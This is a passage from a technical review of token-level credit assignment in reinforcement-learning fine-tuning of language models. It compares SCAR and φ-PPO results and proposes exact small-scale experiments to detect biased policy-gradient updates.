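Cao and colleagues found that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, SCAR's summaries beat those of the final-reward baseline in 61.2% of comparisons and those of the attention method in 60.3%. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. These results suggest that SCAR's higher scores at least partly reflect better text. They also confirm that the policies differ, because policies that had reached the same optimum would write the same responses with the same probabilities and win equally often.

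How SCAR's training speed compares with other methods depends on whether it assigns credit to tokens or phrases. On TL;DR, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with a credit for every token and 7 with a credit for every phrase. The token version had a lower reward per GPU-hour than the attention method, and the phrase version had a higher one than all the baselines, though that comparison uses only one run per method.

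### Tasks with a known best policy

Li and colleagues used small artificial tasks in which the best action is known at every step, so they could check whether a run had found it. They counted a run as a success if its policy gave the best action a probability above 0.9 in every state where the choice matters, for 200 episodes in a row.

In the Skill-versus-Luck task, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The best policy takes the skill branch and then the right final action. Every reward also includes zero-mean random noise. Training was limited to 3,000 episodes, with 50 runs at each noise level.

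Without noise, several established methods matched or beat φ-PPO. Li and colleagues attributed φ-PPO's slight shortfall to estimating credits from only one simulated replay per episode. With a noise standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did best and both REINFORCE and PPO failed. In a simpler task in the appendix, where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise is 10, the success rates were 100% for φ-PPO, about 58% for REINFORCE and about 5% for PPO.

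The cause of failure is much clearer here than in the language-model experiments. PPO was training on the original reward, and zero-mean noise doesn't change the optimal policy. So a learner with the right objective can fail 95% of the time just because the signal is too noisy. The low scores of the final-reward baselines on IMDB and TL;DR could have the same cause.

The Combinatorial Lock is the chain task mentioned earlier, with 5 to 25 steps. The agent can take a shortcut at any point for slightly less than half the return of completing the chain. Each run began with one successful episode in memory, so the experiment tested whether a method could learn from a success it had already seen. φ-PPO with a replay system that favours high-credit episodes was the only method that scaled beyond 10 steps, and all the baselines had collapsed by 15. Both parts were necessary, since φ-PPO without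 this replay lost the successful episode among the failures, and PPO with the replay also failed.

The method ran 16 replays for every real episode, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needed fewer episodes but not less total simulation.

These successes fit the earlier finding that φ-PPO's credits are on average positive multiples of the advantage. They don't test whether variation in those multiples could do harm when updates from different states push a shared parameter in opposite directions. In the lock, the right action is the same at every step, so the updates from all states push in the same direction. The competing algorithms also differ in their critics, replay and simulations, so their results don't isolate the effect of choosing full return, reward-to-go or own-share updates.

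### A test that could decide

A direct test needs a task with few enough responses to list them all. One such task extends the earlier two-token example, where ab scores 1.0 and ac scores 0.8, by adding a third response, db, which scores 0.9. The prefix d scores 0.7, and the other partial texts keep their scores.

The table shows the average score at the end of training, calculated for a policy with a separate parameter for each choice. Every choice starts at 50%, and training uses exact average updates with no KL penalty.

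| Credits | Full return | Reward-to-go | Own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score on the last token | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Shapley values | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Increases in prefix score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Advantages, recalculated after each update | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first three rows, each response's credits add up to its score. In the last row, they add up to the score minus the policy's current average, which is the same for all responses. Training on the full return therefore finds the best response every time.

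With Shapley values and reward-to-go, the policy learns the wrong token after a and then switches to db, as before. With prefix scores, when each token learns only from its own share, the policy also ends at db, because d receives 0.7 at the first step and a receives 0.4. If the whole score goes to the last token and each token learns only from its own share, the first token never receives credit, so the choice between a and d stays at 50%.

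In the three runs that end at 0.9, the policy went from an even mixture to writing db every time. The first and last scores don't show this change, because the untrained policy also averaged 0.9.

A more realistic version could use a real reward model. With four words to choose from and responses of one to five words, there are 1,364 possible responses. Adding a mask as a fifth "word" makes 3,905 texts, and scoring them all would give every Shapley value and prefix score exactly. Because the responses vary in length, the experiment would also expose any length bias. With a KL penalty, the highest possible J is β log Z, as derived earlier, and a policy π falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

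Each type of credit would then go through training with each of the three updates. The gradient of the KL penalty should be complete in every run, so that only the treatment of the credits differs. Since the experimenter can sum over all responses, two quantities are available at the end without sampling error, namely the average update that the run was using and the true gradient of J:

- If the average update isn't zero, the run hasn't finished.
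- If the average update is zero but the true gradient isn't, the update is biased.
- If both are zero and J is still below its maximum, the run is stuck, which can happen when the policy's parameters are shared between prefixes.

Reward curves can't separate these cases. The penalty is necessary for this check because, without it, probabilities approach 0 or 1 and both quantities vanish even at a bad policy. If a run with the full return also misses the optimum and isn't stuck, the totals are wrong, perhaps because of an uncorrected base value.

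Repeating the runs with sampled responses and several seeds would measure speed separately from bias. Replacing the table of parameters with a small neural network would show how much shared parameters matter. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, although the tasks used by Li and colleagues come close.

A full-size model has too many possible responses to list, but researchers can run a weaker check. They can take the policy with the highest J from any run and continue training it with the suspect method at a small learning rate. If J falls steadily across several seeds, the method is moving the policy away from a better one, so its update is biased or its objective differs from J. If J holds steady or rises, the method may still be biased, but there is one less reason to suspect it.

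A control that uses the full return with the same Shapley credits would be just as informative for SCAR. It should learn on average exactly as the final-reward baseline does, provided the credits add up to the final reward. If the control scores higher, the credits probably don't add up to that reward. If it matches the baseline while reward-to-go still scores 9.27 on IMDB, the gain comes from leaving out the earlier credits, which can also introduce the bias.
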